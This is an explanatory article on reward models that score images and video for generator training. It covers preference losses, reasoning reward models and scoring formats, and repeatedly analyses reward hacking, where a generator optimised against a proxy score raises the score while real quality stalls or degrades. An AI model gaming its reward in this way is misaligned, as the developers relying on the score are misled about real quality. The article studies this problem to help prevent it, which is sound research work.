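# Reward models that reason before scoring images and video, and whether they resist reward hacking

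## What does a reward model do for an image or video generator, and what is reward hacking?

A reward model scores another model's outputs, and those scores are used to train that other model. For image and video generators, it takes the place of a human judge. The generator makes several images or videos for a text prompt, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the generator to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers do this during post-training, after the generator has learned from a large collection of captioned images or clips.

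The first reward models for pictures were fairly small networks that output one number. Many newer ones are vision-language models (VLMs), language models that also take images or video as input, and some of these write an assessment of the picture before scoring it. Several research groups say their newer designs are harder to exploit through reward hacking, where the score rises while the pictures get no better or get worse.

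### From noise to a picture

Most current generators are diffusion models or their close relatives, flow-matching models. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that in both, a fixed process gradually turns training images into pure noise, and a network learns to reverse that process. In flow matching, the network learns a velocity, which is how each value in the noisy image should change at each moment.

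The training recipe is short. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, give it for rectified flow, the variant behind many recent video models. Draw a training image and a field of random noise, pick a time t between 0 and 1, and mix the two:

x(t) = (1 − t) · image + t · noise

The network receives the mixture and predicts the difference, noise − image. If a pixel's true value is 0.8 and its noise value is −0.4, the mixture at t = 0.5 is 0.2 and the target velocity is −1.2. Moving from the noise at t = 1 back to t = 0 at that velocity brings the pixel to −0.4 + 1.2 = 0.8, its true value.

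A real network cannot do this in one jump, because many different images could have produced the same noisy mixture. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (McAllister, Aittala and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network's prediction points toward the average of those images. So the generator takes a small step, estimates the velocity again, and repeats (40 times in the paper's experiments). The network also takes the prompt as an input. Video works the same way, with a whole clip instead of a single image.

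This objective does not measure whether anyone likes the result. The network does well if it reproduces the distribution of its training data, which includes many mediocre pictures. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out in *ImageReward* that the training distribution is noisy and differs from the prompts that users actually type. They list the familiar faults: the wrong number of objects, duplicated limbs, styles most people dislike, and harmful content. McAllister and colleagues describe pre-training as packing in as much knowledge of the world as possible, with little concern for quality, and post-training as concentrating the outputs on desirable ones. Nobody can write "better composed" or "more expressive lighting" as a formula, so developers have to optimise a measurable substitute, a *proxy reward*, and hope that it covers most of what they want.

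### Learning a score from preference pairs

A learned proxy is usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of two outputs for the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. Xu and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine images per prompt and split each ranking into pairs, producing 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, collected choices from people who were using a web app to make pictures. The later sets are larger. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, assembled 1.17 million comparisons, and Liu and colleagues gathered 182,000 video pairs, judged separately on visual quality, motion quality and fit to the prompt.

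To turn pairs into a score, researchers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. It assumes that each output has a hidden strength r, and that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training minimises the loss −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), averaged over all pairs. Suppose the reward model scores the preferred image 1.2 and the other 0.4. The gap of 0.8 gives a predicted probability of 0.69 for the human choice and a loss of 0.37. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17, so training would correct them much more strongly. A gap of 3 in favour of the preferred image gives a loss of only 0.05.

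Adding 10 to every Bradley-Terry score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so the scores have no natural zero and no fixed level that means "good". The loss also never quite reaches zero, so training keeps pushing scores apart even on pairs that the model already orders correctly. In *Z-Reward*, Jin, Cai and colleagues (2026) object that the margin can keep growing even when both scores should stay near the values human raters gave. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a VLM's scores with a Bradley-Terry-style objective and saw preferred images drift toward the top of the scale and rejected ones toward the bottom.

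Ties cause a related problem. Liu and colleagues found that a plain Bradley-Terry model often gave quite different scores to two videos that annotators had called equal. When they switched to a version that includes ties as an outcome, the scores of tied videos moved closer together. Under their settings, this version gives two equally scored videos a two-thirds chance of a tie. They also found that training on pairwise comparisons produced a more accurate model than regression on the same annotators' 1-to-5 ratings at every dataset size they tried, probably because annotators can often prefer one of two videos even when they would rate both 4.

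Human preferences are noisy, which limits what any reward model can learn from them. In the ImageReward study, two annotators agreed with each other on about 65% of pairs. The finished reward model picked the image people preferred in 65.1% of test pairs, compared with 54.8% for an off-the-shelf similarity score. A generator trained against ImageReward is therefore optimizing a score that ranks about a third of pairs differently from the human label.

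### From CLIP scorers to models that write

Early scorers such as PickScore and HPSv2 are built on CLIP, a network with one encoder for images and one for text, trained to give a picture and its caption similar encodings. The similarity between the two encodings serves as the score, and fine-tuning on preference pairs brings that score closer to human taste. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore this way on their data. Later comparison tables tend to list ImageReward, from the same period, as a CLIP model, but Xu and colleagues built it on BLIP, a different image-text network, and added a small network that outputs the score. They had tried CLIP and got lower accuracy.

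The next group of reward models replaced the encoder with a VLM. HPSv3 and VideoReward (from Liu and colleagues' VideoAlign project) both start from Qwen2-VL, an open VLM, and add a regression head, a small layer that maps the VLM's internal state to a number. HPSv3 outputs a mean and a spread so that the training loss can account for uncertain labels. Like the CLIP models, these are scalar reward models, which take a prompt and an image or video and output a numerical score without generating any text.

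Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025) argued in *RewardDance* that a regression head leaves much of what a VLM has learned unused, because the VLM was trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) rather than a numerical score. RewardDance instead gives the VLM two images and asks whether one is better than the other. The reward is the probability the model assigns to the token "yes". A reward model whose score comes from its token predictions is called a generative reward model.

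Reasoning reward models write a rationale before they score. The 8-billion-parameter model in *RationalRewards* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) writes a justification and a score for each of several aspects, including faithfulness to the prompt, physical and visual quality, and text rendering. The Thinking Reward Model, released by Bai and colleagues in October 2026, first writes a list of yes-or-no checks for the particular image, then answers them, then gives a score.

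### When the score and the quality part ways

Reward hacking is older than any of these models. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the true reward, which captures what people want, from the proxy reward, which training optimises. The pair is *hackable* if some change in behaviour raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

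Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms. The owner values each clean room at 1, but the robot earns a reward only for cleaning the attic. If the robot switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic, its reward rises from 0 to 1, while the value to the owner falls from 2 to 1.

Skalse and colleagues then prove that if every possible randomised behaviour is allowed, the only unhackable pairs of rewards are trivial ones, where one reward is constant or both rank all behaviours identically. They concede that the definition is conservative, since it counts a pair as hackable if a harmful change exists, even if training would never find it. Still, a learned score for pictures will essentially never match human judgment exactly, so "resistant to hacking" can only sensibly mean that the score can be optimised further before it misleads.

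Definitions differ on where hacking begins. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a system as hacking if optimising the proxy has left it with less true reward than the base policy, the behaviour it began with. A looser definition counts any stretch of training in which the proxy reward rises while quality stalls or falls. If a generator improves for 500 steps and then gets steadily worse as its proxy reward keeps rising, but stays better than the original, it is hacking only under the looser definition. The looser definition is the useful one for deciding when to stop training.

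A reward model that works well enough on test pairs can still fail once a generator is trained to maximise its score. The standard explanation, given in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), is that the reward model has learned from a limited range of outputs. Strong optimisation moves the generator toward outputs that were rare or absent in that range, where the score depends more on surface features that used to accompany quality. McAllister and colleagues add that an image generator's pre-training ties every aspect of the picture to the data, whereas post-training controls only what the reward measures, so everything else can drift. Current systems still have the problem. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled text that no one requested.

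How reward hacking develops during optimisation is best documented for language models. Tracking it requires so many quality judgments that collecting them from humans would be expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimised a language model against each proxy, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

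The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose, peaked and fell. As the measure of optimisation they used d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's output distribution has moved from where it began. For best-of-n sampling, where one draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed d(α − β log d), with α and β fitted to each case. With made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve reaches its maximum of 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among roughly 150 answers. At d = 3, or about 22,000 answers, it is back down to 0.75. Someone watching only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

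They also found that larger proxies and more preference data led to better gold scores. Size and data therefore affect how long a reward model stays reliable during optimization, even without reasoning, so a fair test of reasoning in visual reward models has to keep both fixed.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later found that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min{log M, K}, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and risks doing damage. Adding data raises this limit slowly, since going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons increases √log M by only about a tenth. The formula closely fitted their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

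These results all come from experiments on text that used a model in place of a human. There is no strong reason to expect the same coefficients for images, and image experiments need another measure of true quality, such as human raters or a scorer not used in training.

### What exactly is supposed to help?

Visual reward models involve three separate design choices: whether the score comes from predicted tokens or from a regression head, whether the model writes any reasoning, and whether it writes that reasoning before the score, though papers often treat "generative" and "reasoning" as nearly the same thing. Reasoning written after the score cannot influence it, because a VLM generates text from left to right and each token's probability depends only on what precedes it.

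| Reward model | Where the score comes from | Does it write reasoning before the score? |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | Image-text similarity | No |
| ImageReward, HPSv3, VideoReward | Regression head | No |
| RewardDance, as used in reinforcement learning | Probability of "yes" | No, the verdict comes first |
| RationalRewards, Thinking Reward Model | Predicted tokens | Yes |
| DeScore | Regression head | Yes |
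| Z-Reward teacher | Probabilities of score tokens | Yes |
| Z-Reward student | Probabilities of score tokens | No, but it learned from a teacher that does |

RewardDance is the case most likely to mislead. Wu and colleagues trained it on written reasoning placed both before and after the verdict, and their comparison table lists it as having such data. For reinforcement learning, though, they chose the verdict-first format to save time, so any contribution from reasoning came from the reward model's training. DeScore, the video reward model in *Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), has the opposite combination. It writes its reasoning first and then passes everything to a regression head, so it reasons without being generative.

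The RationalRewards paper makes the clearest claim that reasoning protects against reward hacking. Wang and colleagues argue that scalar models are vulnerable because they compress evaluation into one number that "can be inflated by exploiting biases without genuine quality improvement". They say that having to write coherent reasoning on several dimensions before scoring acts as "an implicit regularization". "Reward inflation without corresponding visual evidence becomes difficult", they write, when the model must justify each score. They also report that reward and quality rose together throughout their training runs.

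Wu and colleagues claim more boldly to "resolve the persistent challenge" of reward hacking, but they attribute the resistance to a different cause, large generative reward models. Their evidence is that rewards stay widely spread late in training. DeScore makes a third argument, about how the reward model learns. A preference label records which video won but not why, so a scalar model may learn any shortcut that fits the labels, while written reasoning supplies the missing detail.

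These arguments lead to different predictions. If the benefit comes from what the reward model learned, it could survive when the model stops writing rationales, which is the assumption behind the Z-Reward student. If it comes from justifying each score, removing the rationales should bring the weakness back. The second argument also requires the rationale to follow from the picture and the score from the rationale. Reinforcement learning enforces neither, because the generator's reward is the score alone.

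## How does a written assessment become a number?

For each token it writes, a VLM computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by those probabilities. Reinforcement learning needs a single number per image, and developers can take that number from the finished text, from the probabilities at one position in the text, or from the network's internal state. Which source they use determines how finely the reward separates similar images and how much, if at all, it depends on the written reasoning.

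### Parsed scores and expected scores

The simplest method is to ask the VLM for a score in a fixed format and extract it with a text-matching rule. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UniWorld-V2*, a study that fine-tuned image-editing models, write this as

s = Parse(R)

where R is the VLM's whole response. They object that parsing throws away the model's uncertainty. A VLM that is certain of a 4 and one that wavers between 4 and 5 can both end up writing 4.

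The expected score keeps that information. It is the average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability of each score token:

s = Σ w(r) · p(r | X, T)

Here r ranges over the score tokens, w(r) is the number token r stands for, X is the input, and T is the text the VLM writes before the score. T is empty if the VLM writes no reasoning.

Suppose the VLM gives image A a probability of 0.6 on score 4 and 0.4 on score 5, and gives image B 0.6 on score 4 and 0.4 on score 3. Then

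A: 0.6 · 4 + 0.4 · 5 = 4.4
B: 0.6 · 4 + 0.4 · 3 = 3.6

If the software always picks the most probable token, both images parse to 4 and get the same reward. If it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, A beats B 64% of the time and ties the other 36%. Averaging the parsed scores over many draws would give about 4.4 for A and 3.6 for B. The expected score gives the same averages after a single call.

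*UniWorld-V2* uses a scale from 0 to 5 and rescales the result to between 0 and 1, so 4.4 becomes 0.88 and 3.6 becomes 0.72. The formula counts only the score tokens, so if 5% of the probability went to other tokens, A's score would fall from 4.4 to 4.18 even though the relative odds of 4 and 5 had not changed. Dividing by the total probability of the score tokens fixes this.

Jin and colleagues compared parsed and expected scores while training their Z-Reward teacher, which is itself a reward model, with reinforcement learning. In this training, the VLM writes several assessments of an image, and each gets a higher reward the closer its score is to the human score. They made the comparison with GRPO, a common algorithm that compares several outputs for the same input, and with their own extension of it, which also trains the score probabilities directly on human scores. All other settings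 stayed the same. Under both algorithms, expected scores led to higher preference accuracy than parsed scores. This also held on the easier pairs, where the human scores differed by more than half a point.

Jin and colleagues' explanation is that expected scores of 3.8 and 4.2 both appear as 4 in the text. Their formula divides the error by the scale's range and subtracts the result from 1. If the human score is 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, the two assessments receive rewards of 0.825 and 0.925, so training favours the better one. With parsed scores, both receive 0.875, so training favours neither. This is good evidence that expected scores help a reward model learn. It is weaker evidence about what a generator should be trained on, because they did not repeat the comparison on an image generator.

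Finer scores can also do harm there. Many algorithms for training generators subtract the group's average reward from each image's reward, then divide by the group's standard deviation. In a group made up of A and B, the two images get +1 and −1. But two images with expected scores of 4.01 and 3.99 would also get +1 and −1, even if the gap is pure noise, while parsing would have treated them as equal. *UniWorld-V2* illustrates this problem using an instruction to turn a car red, where nearly every attempt succeeds. Its training procedure discards groups with a high average score and a small spread.

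Reasoning complicates the expected score further, because the probabilities now depend on the rationale the VLM writes. If the rationale ends by calling the image "worth a 4", nearly all the probability will probably fall on 4, and the expected score will be close to the parsed one. The uncertainty is now in the rationale, since a second attempt might have ended with a 5. Capturing it would require generating several rationales and averaging their scores, which multiplies the computation. Li, Liu and colleagues warn that reasoning can skew the distribution of expected scores. Their own reward model scores without reasoning, partly because that version agreed best with human choices in their tests.

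### The probability of "yes"

RewardDance avoids rating scales. Wu and colleagues write its reward, the probability that the VLM answers "yes" when asked whether image 2 is better than image 1, as

r = P("yes" | image 1, image 2, prompt, instructions)

The answer is one word, but the reward can take any value between 0 and 1. A VLM computes its probabilities from raw values called logits. If "yes" and "no" share nearly all the probability, r equals σ(z_yes − z_no), where σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. A logit gap of 1 gives a reward of 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95.

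Unlike a Bradley-Terry score, this reward depends on which opponent the image is compared with. The formula also doesn't guarantee that the probability that A beats B and the probability that B beats A add up to 1. Wu and colleagues pick the opponents by generating up to 16 images per prompt, comparing them in pairs and keeping the best as references. When they trained Seedream 3.0, ByteDance's image generator, against the two best of 16 images, human raters scored its fit to the prompt at 83.6 out of 100, compared with 80.6 when the references were the two worst. A likely reason is that most new images easily beat a poor reference, so their rewards are all close to 1.

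They also built a pointwise version, which sees one image and answers whether it meets a quality standard. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, they compared it with a regression head and with the pairwise version:

| Way of reading the score | Prompt alignment, FLUX.1-dev | Prompt alignment, Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Regression head, one image | 70.8 | 80.7 |
| Probability of "yes", one image | 71.6 | 81.0 |
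| Probability of "yes", with a reference image | 73.0 | 81.6 |

Replacing the regression head with a token probability gained less than a point on both FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, and Seedream. Adding a reference image gained 1.4 points on FLUX.1-dev and 0.6 on Seedream.

Other pairwise reward models only name a winner. A single verdict gives an image only a 1 or a 0, so developers who want a graded reward have to compare each image with several others and count its wins. Comparing every pair in a group of 16 takes 120 calls to the model. In the DeScore paper, Wang and colleagues prefer a reward model that scores each video alone, partly because it doesn't need reference videos or pairwise comparisons.

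### Why the order of the output matters

The RewardDance formula does not condition on a rationale, because Wu and colleagues use the verdict-first format during generator training. One of their examples begins with "Yes" and then explains that the dog in image 1 has black ears although the prompt asked for white ones. The reward is available as soon as the VLM computes the probabilities for its first token, so the software never needs to generate the reasons.

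A reward that used the reasoning would be

r = P("yes" | image 1, image 2, prompt, instructions, rationale)

and its value could be quite different. After writing that the dog's ears are black, the VLM has that observation in front of it as text when it computes the probability of "yes". A VLM that answers first must get everything it needs from the images in one pass.

### A rubric and its average

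RationalRewards writes more before it is done. Wang and colleagues have it grade four dimensions from 1 to 4, with a description for each level:

| Dimension | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text faithfulness | All key elements match the request | Minor details missing or wrong | Some key elements missing or altered | Key elements missing or contradicted |
| Image faithfulness (editing only) | Relevant parts of the source image preserved | A few aspects mishandled | Key aspects lost or distorted | Source image ignored or destroyed |
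| Physical and visual quality | Plausible, no visible artifacts | Small but noticeable flaws | Clear errors, such as floating objects | Severe errors, such as impossible geometry |
| Text rendering | Correct and legible | Minor misspellings | Major misspellings or distortion | Unreadable or missing |

The prompt specifies decimal scores, which can be finer than whole numbers. In an invented example that follows the paper's template for judging a single image, the request is to replace a parked car with a blue bicycle and make the shop sign read "OPEN".

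> The user wants a blue bicycle where the car was and a sign that reads OPEN. The rest of the street should stay the same.
>
> 1. Text faithfulness. Score: 3.6. Justification: A bicycle has replaced the car and the shop has a sign, but the bicycle is more green than blue.
>
> 2. Image faithfulness. Score: 3.8. Justification: The street and the pedestrians match the source image. One window frame has changed slightly.
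>
> 3. Physical and visual quality. Score: 2.6. Justification: The rear wheel floats above the road and the bicycle casts no shadow.
>
> 4. Text rendering. Score: 2.0. Justification: The sign reads OPFN.
>
> Summary: The edit mostly follows the request, but the sign is misspelled and the bicycle doesn't appear to stand on the street.

The reward is the plain average of the dimensions that apply:

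r = (1 / |D|) · Σ s_d, summed over the dimensions d in D

In the example, the reward is (3.6 + 3.8 + 2.6 + 2.0) / 4 = 3.0. The average excludes dimensions marked as not applicable. Image faithfulness never applies when a generator works from a text prompt alone, and text rendering applies only if the prompt asks for text, so for many text-to-image prompts the reward is the average of two scores. If the generator adds garbled text that the prompt didn't ask for, the reward falls only if the VLM gives the image a lower score for text faithfulness or visual quality.

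The template for scoring a single image, which is the kind of judgment generator training uses, also puts each score before its justification. Wang and colleagues describe a model that reasons first and scores afterwards, and their template for comparing two images does put the justification first. In the single-image template, the text-faithfulness score can draw on the opening restatement of the request but not on its own justification. The quality score can draw on what the VLM has written about the first two dimensions, but not on the comment about the floating wheel. If the model keeps to this layout during generator training, only part of its reasoning comes before the scores. That weakens the paper's argument that having to justify each score makes scores hard to inflate, because the model has already written each score when it starts to justify it.

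A weakness of averaging is that a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ThinkRL-Edit*, a study of edits that require some inference, that an unedited image can score very high for consistency with the original. On the RationalRewards scale, an unedited image might get 1 for text faithfulness, 4 for image faithfulness and 4 for quality, an average of 3.0. An edit that fully carries out the request but damages the background might get 4, 2 and 3, which also averages 3.0, so the reward would not favor it over the unedited image.

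To fix this, they rank the sampled images on every dimension and train only on those whose order is the same on all of them. The two images above could not both be included, because one ranks higher on text faithfulness and the other on image faithfulness. Compared with using a weighted average, this raised the trained editor's instruction-following score from 68.0 to 71.2. Visual consistency fell slightly, from 78.8 to 77.5, as one would expect if the average had rewarded it too much.

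### Checklists instead of ratings

Li and colleagues also did away with the rating for instruction following. They found that a VLM asked for a score from 1 to 5 often gave different answers when it judged the same edit again, especially if the request was complicated. Instead, they have Gemini, Google's multimodal model, look at the original image and the instruction and write a set of yes-or-no questions. A second VLM, Qwen3-VL, answers them for each edited image, and the score is the share of answers that are "yes":

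s = (number of "yes" answers) / (number of questions)

Suppose the instruction is to show an ice cream after an hour in the sun. The questions might be whether the ice cream has lost its shape, whether there is melted ice cream below it, whether the cone is still there, and whether the scene is still in daylight. An edit that passes three of the four gets 0.75. Every edit of that image is scored on the same questions, so the scores are easier to compare than if the VLM made up new criteria each time, as the Thinking Reward Model does.

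With a checklist, the final score is calculated from the VLM's answers. A VLM that chooses the score itself can write a harsh rationale and then give a high score, but a checklist prevents it from answering "no" to three questions out of four and still giving 0.9. The individual answers can still be wrong, and the score doesn't reflect anything the questions leave out. The score is also coarse, since four questions allow only five different scores. A trivial failure lowers it as much as a serious one unless someone weights the questions.

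When Li and colleagues replaced the 1-to-5 rating with the checklist and kept the weighted average, the trained editor's instruction-following score rose from 64.3 to 68.0. Visual consistency rose from 77.1 to 78.8, and visual quality barely changed. Part of the gain probably comes from Gemini's knowledge rather than the yes-or-no format, because Gemini works out what the instruction implies before Qwen3-VL sees the edit. A fairer comparison would give the same checklist to a VLM that still rates from 1 to 5.

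### A regression head after the reasoning

DeScore has the VLM write its reasoning and then ignores the score in the text. Its instructions ask for grades of 0, 1 or 2 on a video's subject, dynamics, camera work, environment and style, followed by an overall score between 1 and 5. When the VLM has finished, the software adds one more token, a *query token* whose content the model learned during training. The network processes the video, the prompt, the reasoning and the query token together. Its internal state at the last position, a vector h, goes through a regression head Φ:

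s = Φ(h)

The result is an ordinary real number, with no fixed scale. Two videos with identical written grades can still get different rewards.

Wang and colleagues chose this design because they consider score tokens hard to train. The usual token-prediction loss treats the possible scores as unrelated categories, so when the right answer is 5, it penalizes a 4 about as much as a 1. Reinforcement learning can make a bad score less likely, but it does not indicate whether the score should have been higher or lower. When the score is a real number, the Bradley-Terry loss can push the preferred video's score up and the other one's down.

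This objection is good against parsed scores but less so against expected scores. An expected score of 3.6 that should be 4.4 is 0.8 too low, so the error has both a direction and a size. Jin and colleagues train on such differences without a regression head.

A drawback of DeScore's design is a looser link between the written reasoning and the reward. Wang and colleagues hid the reasoning at random during the first stage of training so that the head would also learn to score from the video and prompt. They present the result as a strength, and show a case where DeScore ranks two videos correctly despite flawed reasoning. This matters for reward hacking because sound reasoning does not guarantee an accurate score either, and a developer who reads the rationales to check on the reward may be reading text that the head largely disregarded.

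A score read from tokens may still not depend mainly on the written reasoning. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the score from Z-Reward's teacher sometimes depends more on direct training against human scores than on the reasoning before it. They describe these cases as a minority and suggest adding explicit checks that the score and the reasoning agree.

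## How are these models taught to reason about pictures and video?

Preference pairs don't include people's reasons, so a VLM needs other training data to learn to write assessments. Paying people to write tens of thousands of examples would be very expensive. Developers can instead have a stronger VLM write them, or let the reward model write its own and reinforce the ones that end in the human choice. With the second method, the reward model itself receives rewards during training, so this section calls the model being trained the judge to keep the two kinds of reward apart.

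### Explaining an answer that is already known

Wang and colleagues trained RationalRewards on rationales produced by the PARROT (Preference-Anchored Rationalization) method. They started with about 80,000 preference pairs, 30,000 of them for image editing, and used the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL as a teacher.

The teacher receives the request, both images and the human preference, which is given in a line that begins "Hint: human preference is". It compares the images on each dimension of the rubric and writes a justification, two scores and a winner. Even strong VLMs often disagree with people about subtle differences, so without the hint the teacher would write many fluent explanations of the wrong choice.

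The software then filters the rationales by showing the teacher each of its own rationales without the hint and asking which image is preferred. It keeps the rationale if the answer matches the human choice. About 72% pass, which leaves roughly 57,600 pairs. Some rejected rationales describe things that are not in the picture, such as a sunset. Others argue for the wrong image despite the hint, particularly when the two images are close in quality, or offer praise too general to favor either one.

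Finally, an 8-billion-parameter student learns to write the surviving rationales and their verdicts from the request and the images alone.

Wang and colleagues derive these steps from a bound that statisticians use when part of the data is missing. Let x be the request and the two images, y the human choice, and z the rationale, which nobody wrote down. The probability that the student gives to the human choice is a sum over every rationale it could write:

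P(y | x) = Σ P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

Nobody can compute a sum over all possible texts. The method therefore brings in q(z | x, y), the distribution of rationales that the teacher writes when it knows the answer. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), and from this it follows that

log P(y | x) ≥ E_q[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

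The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound. Its first term is the average log-probability the student assigns to the human choice when given a teacher rationale. This term is high when the rationales point clearly to the image the human chose, so filtering out those that don't should raise it. The second term is a KL divergence that measures how far the teacher's rationales are from the ones the student would write without knowing the answer. Because the teacher is fixed, reducing this term means ordinary next-token training on the teacher's text.

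As a made-up example, suppose the teacher always writes that a hand in the image on the right has six fingers, and that a student given this sentence assigns the human choice a probability of 0.9. If the untrained student would write the sentence 20% of the time, P(y | x) is at least 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.18. Once training raises the 20% to 90%, this lower bound rises to 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81.

The filter doesn't quite match the first term of the formula, in which the reader of the rationale also has the images. The filter's prompt contains the user's instruction and the full rationale, with all its scores and winners, but lists no images. So the filter checks whether the text implies the right answer, and a rationale that is wrong about the picture can pass unless its errors lead to the wrong verdict. For example, if the teacher invents a sunset in the preferred image and names that image the winner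 on every dimension, the rationale will almost certainly pass.

As a control, Wang and colleagues trained the same student on the same amount of the teacher's output without PARROT. The control's preference accuracy was 4.7 to 17.3 points lower, depending on the test. They attribute this gap to the structured rationales. But the control apparently learned the teacher's own verdicts, including the mistakes, so the human labels alone might explain much of the gap.

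### From comparing two images to scoring one

Generator training usually needs a score for a single image. Wang and colleagues say that a model trained only on comparisons often can't assess an image alone because it has come to rely on having a second one to compare. They therefore also have the teacher write an assessment of one image, scoring it on each dimension with the filtered comparison as a hint. The student trains on these assessments together with the comparisons.

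The evidence lower bound does not cover this step, which Wang and colleagues call pointwise projection. It rests on the assumption that people apply the same standards to one image as to two. They admit two ways in which it can fail:

- *Calibration drift*: the order of two images is right but the scores are off. A good image might get 3.8 and a clearly worse one 3.6.
- *Context dependence*: an image's score depends on which image it was up against. A mediocre portrait might get 3.5 if the comparison praised it next to a botched one, and 2.5 if the comparison listed its faults next to an excellent one.

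They rely on the rubric's decimal scores and level descriptions to limit drift. To reduce context dependence, they tell the teacher to act as if it were judging each image independently. This safeguard seems weak because the same prompt includes the comparison and lets the teacher use whatever is helpful in it. The filter can't catch either problem because it runs earlier, on the comparisons. The student never sees the other image, so at best it can learn the average score that similar images received across their comparisons.

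### Rewarding the judge for correct verdicts

PARROT trains the judge only by imitation. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds reinforcement learning to the judge's training. Its model, UnifiedReward-Think, starts from an existing reward model that could give only short justifications.

The first stage is a *cold start*, a small round of supervised training that teaches the format. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote step-by-step comparisons of image pairs without being told which image people preferred, and the team kept about 5,000 that agreed with the human choice. In the second stage, the judge writes its own reasoning for a much larger mix of image and video tasks, and its correct attempts become new training examples. This is called rejection sampling. The third stage uses GRPO to train the judge on the examples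 it got wrong.

For each of these, the judge writes eight responses. A response earns 1 point for putting its reasoning and answer in the right tags and another for a correct verdict. Suppose all eight are well formed and three are correct, so the rewards are 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 1.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Each correct response has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77, so training makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

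The cold start alone made the judge slightly less accurate than the model it came from, but the two later stages raised its accuracy above that model's. The early examples covered only image pairs, yet the format carried over to video. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a VLM processes a video as a series of images.

In rejection sampling, developers keep only a judge's correct attempts, so they select rationales in proportion to P(z | x) · P(y | x, z), where x is the input, z the rationale and y the right answer. By Bayes' rule, this is the judge's own distribution of rationales given the right answer. PARROT uses a hint to approximate such a distribution with a different model. In rejection sampling the judge gets no hint, so it reasons before reaching its verdict. However, hard pairs yield few correct attempts, and some of those are lucky guesses.

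Neither the filter nor the accuracy reward distinguishes sound reasoning from a lucky guess. Wang and colleagues are aware that a VLM may write plausible reasoning and then answer on some other basis. They argue that a correct answer should come from sound reasoning because the judge has to score each image on several dimensions and add up the scores. But the reward checks only the tags and the verdict, so a judge whose careless scores happen to add up to the right verdict still earns the full 2 points.

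### How often is a correct verdict just luck?

An estimate comes from Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VR-Thinker*, who trained a judge for video. Suppose the judge finds the decisive evidence in a share e of its attempts and otherwise guesses among N equally likely answers. Its accuracy p and its share of lucky answers are then

p = e + (1 − e) / N

lucky share = (1 − e) / N = (1 − p) / (N − 1)

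With three possible answers (first video, second video, tie) and an accuracy of 70%, 15% of all attempts are correct by luck, which is more than a fifth of the correct ones. UnifiedReward-Think had no ties in its training data, and with only two answers the formula gives 30%, or over two fifths of the correct ones. So much of the reasoning that this kind of training reinforces may have missed what made the answer correct.

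VR-Thinker has to give an overall verdict and separate verdicts on fit to the prompt, visual quality and motion. That makes 3⁴ = 81 possible combinations, and the share of lucky guesses falls to 0.375%.

This figure is too optimistic. The formula assumes that a guessing judge picks all 81 combinations equally often, but the better video usually wins on several dimensions at once, so a judge that names the same winner in all four verdicts will be right far more often than 1 time in 81. The estimate also applies only when all four verdicts must be correct, as they must for VR-Thinker's supervised examples. In reinforcement learning, half the accuracy reward is for the overall verdict and half is for the share of dimensions judged correctly, so a judge that guesses the overall verdict and one dimension correctly still earns 0.67 out of 1.

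*VideoScore2* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trains its judge to predict human scores rather than pick a winner. The judge rates one video from 1 to 5 on visual quality, fit to the prompt, and physical plausibility. Its reward is 1 if all three ratings match the human scores, 0.7 if one is off by a point, 0.4 if two are, and 0.1 if all three are. If any rating is off by more than a point, the reward is 0, even if the other two are perfect. A random guess would match all three scores only once in 125 tries, so partial credit lets the judge get some reward more often.

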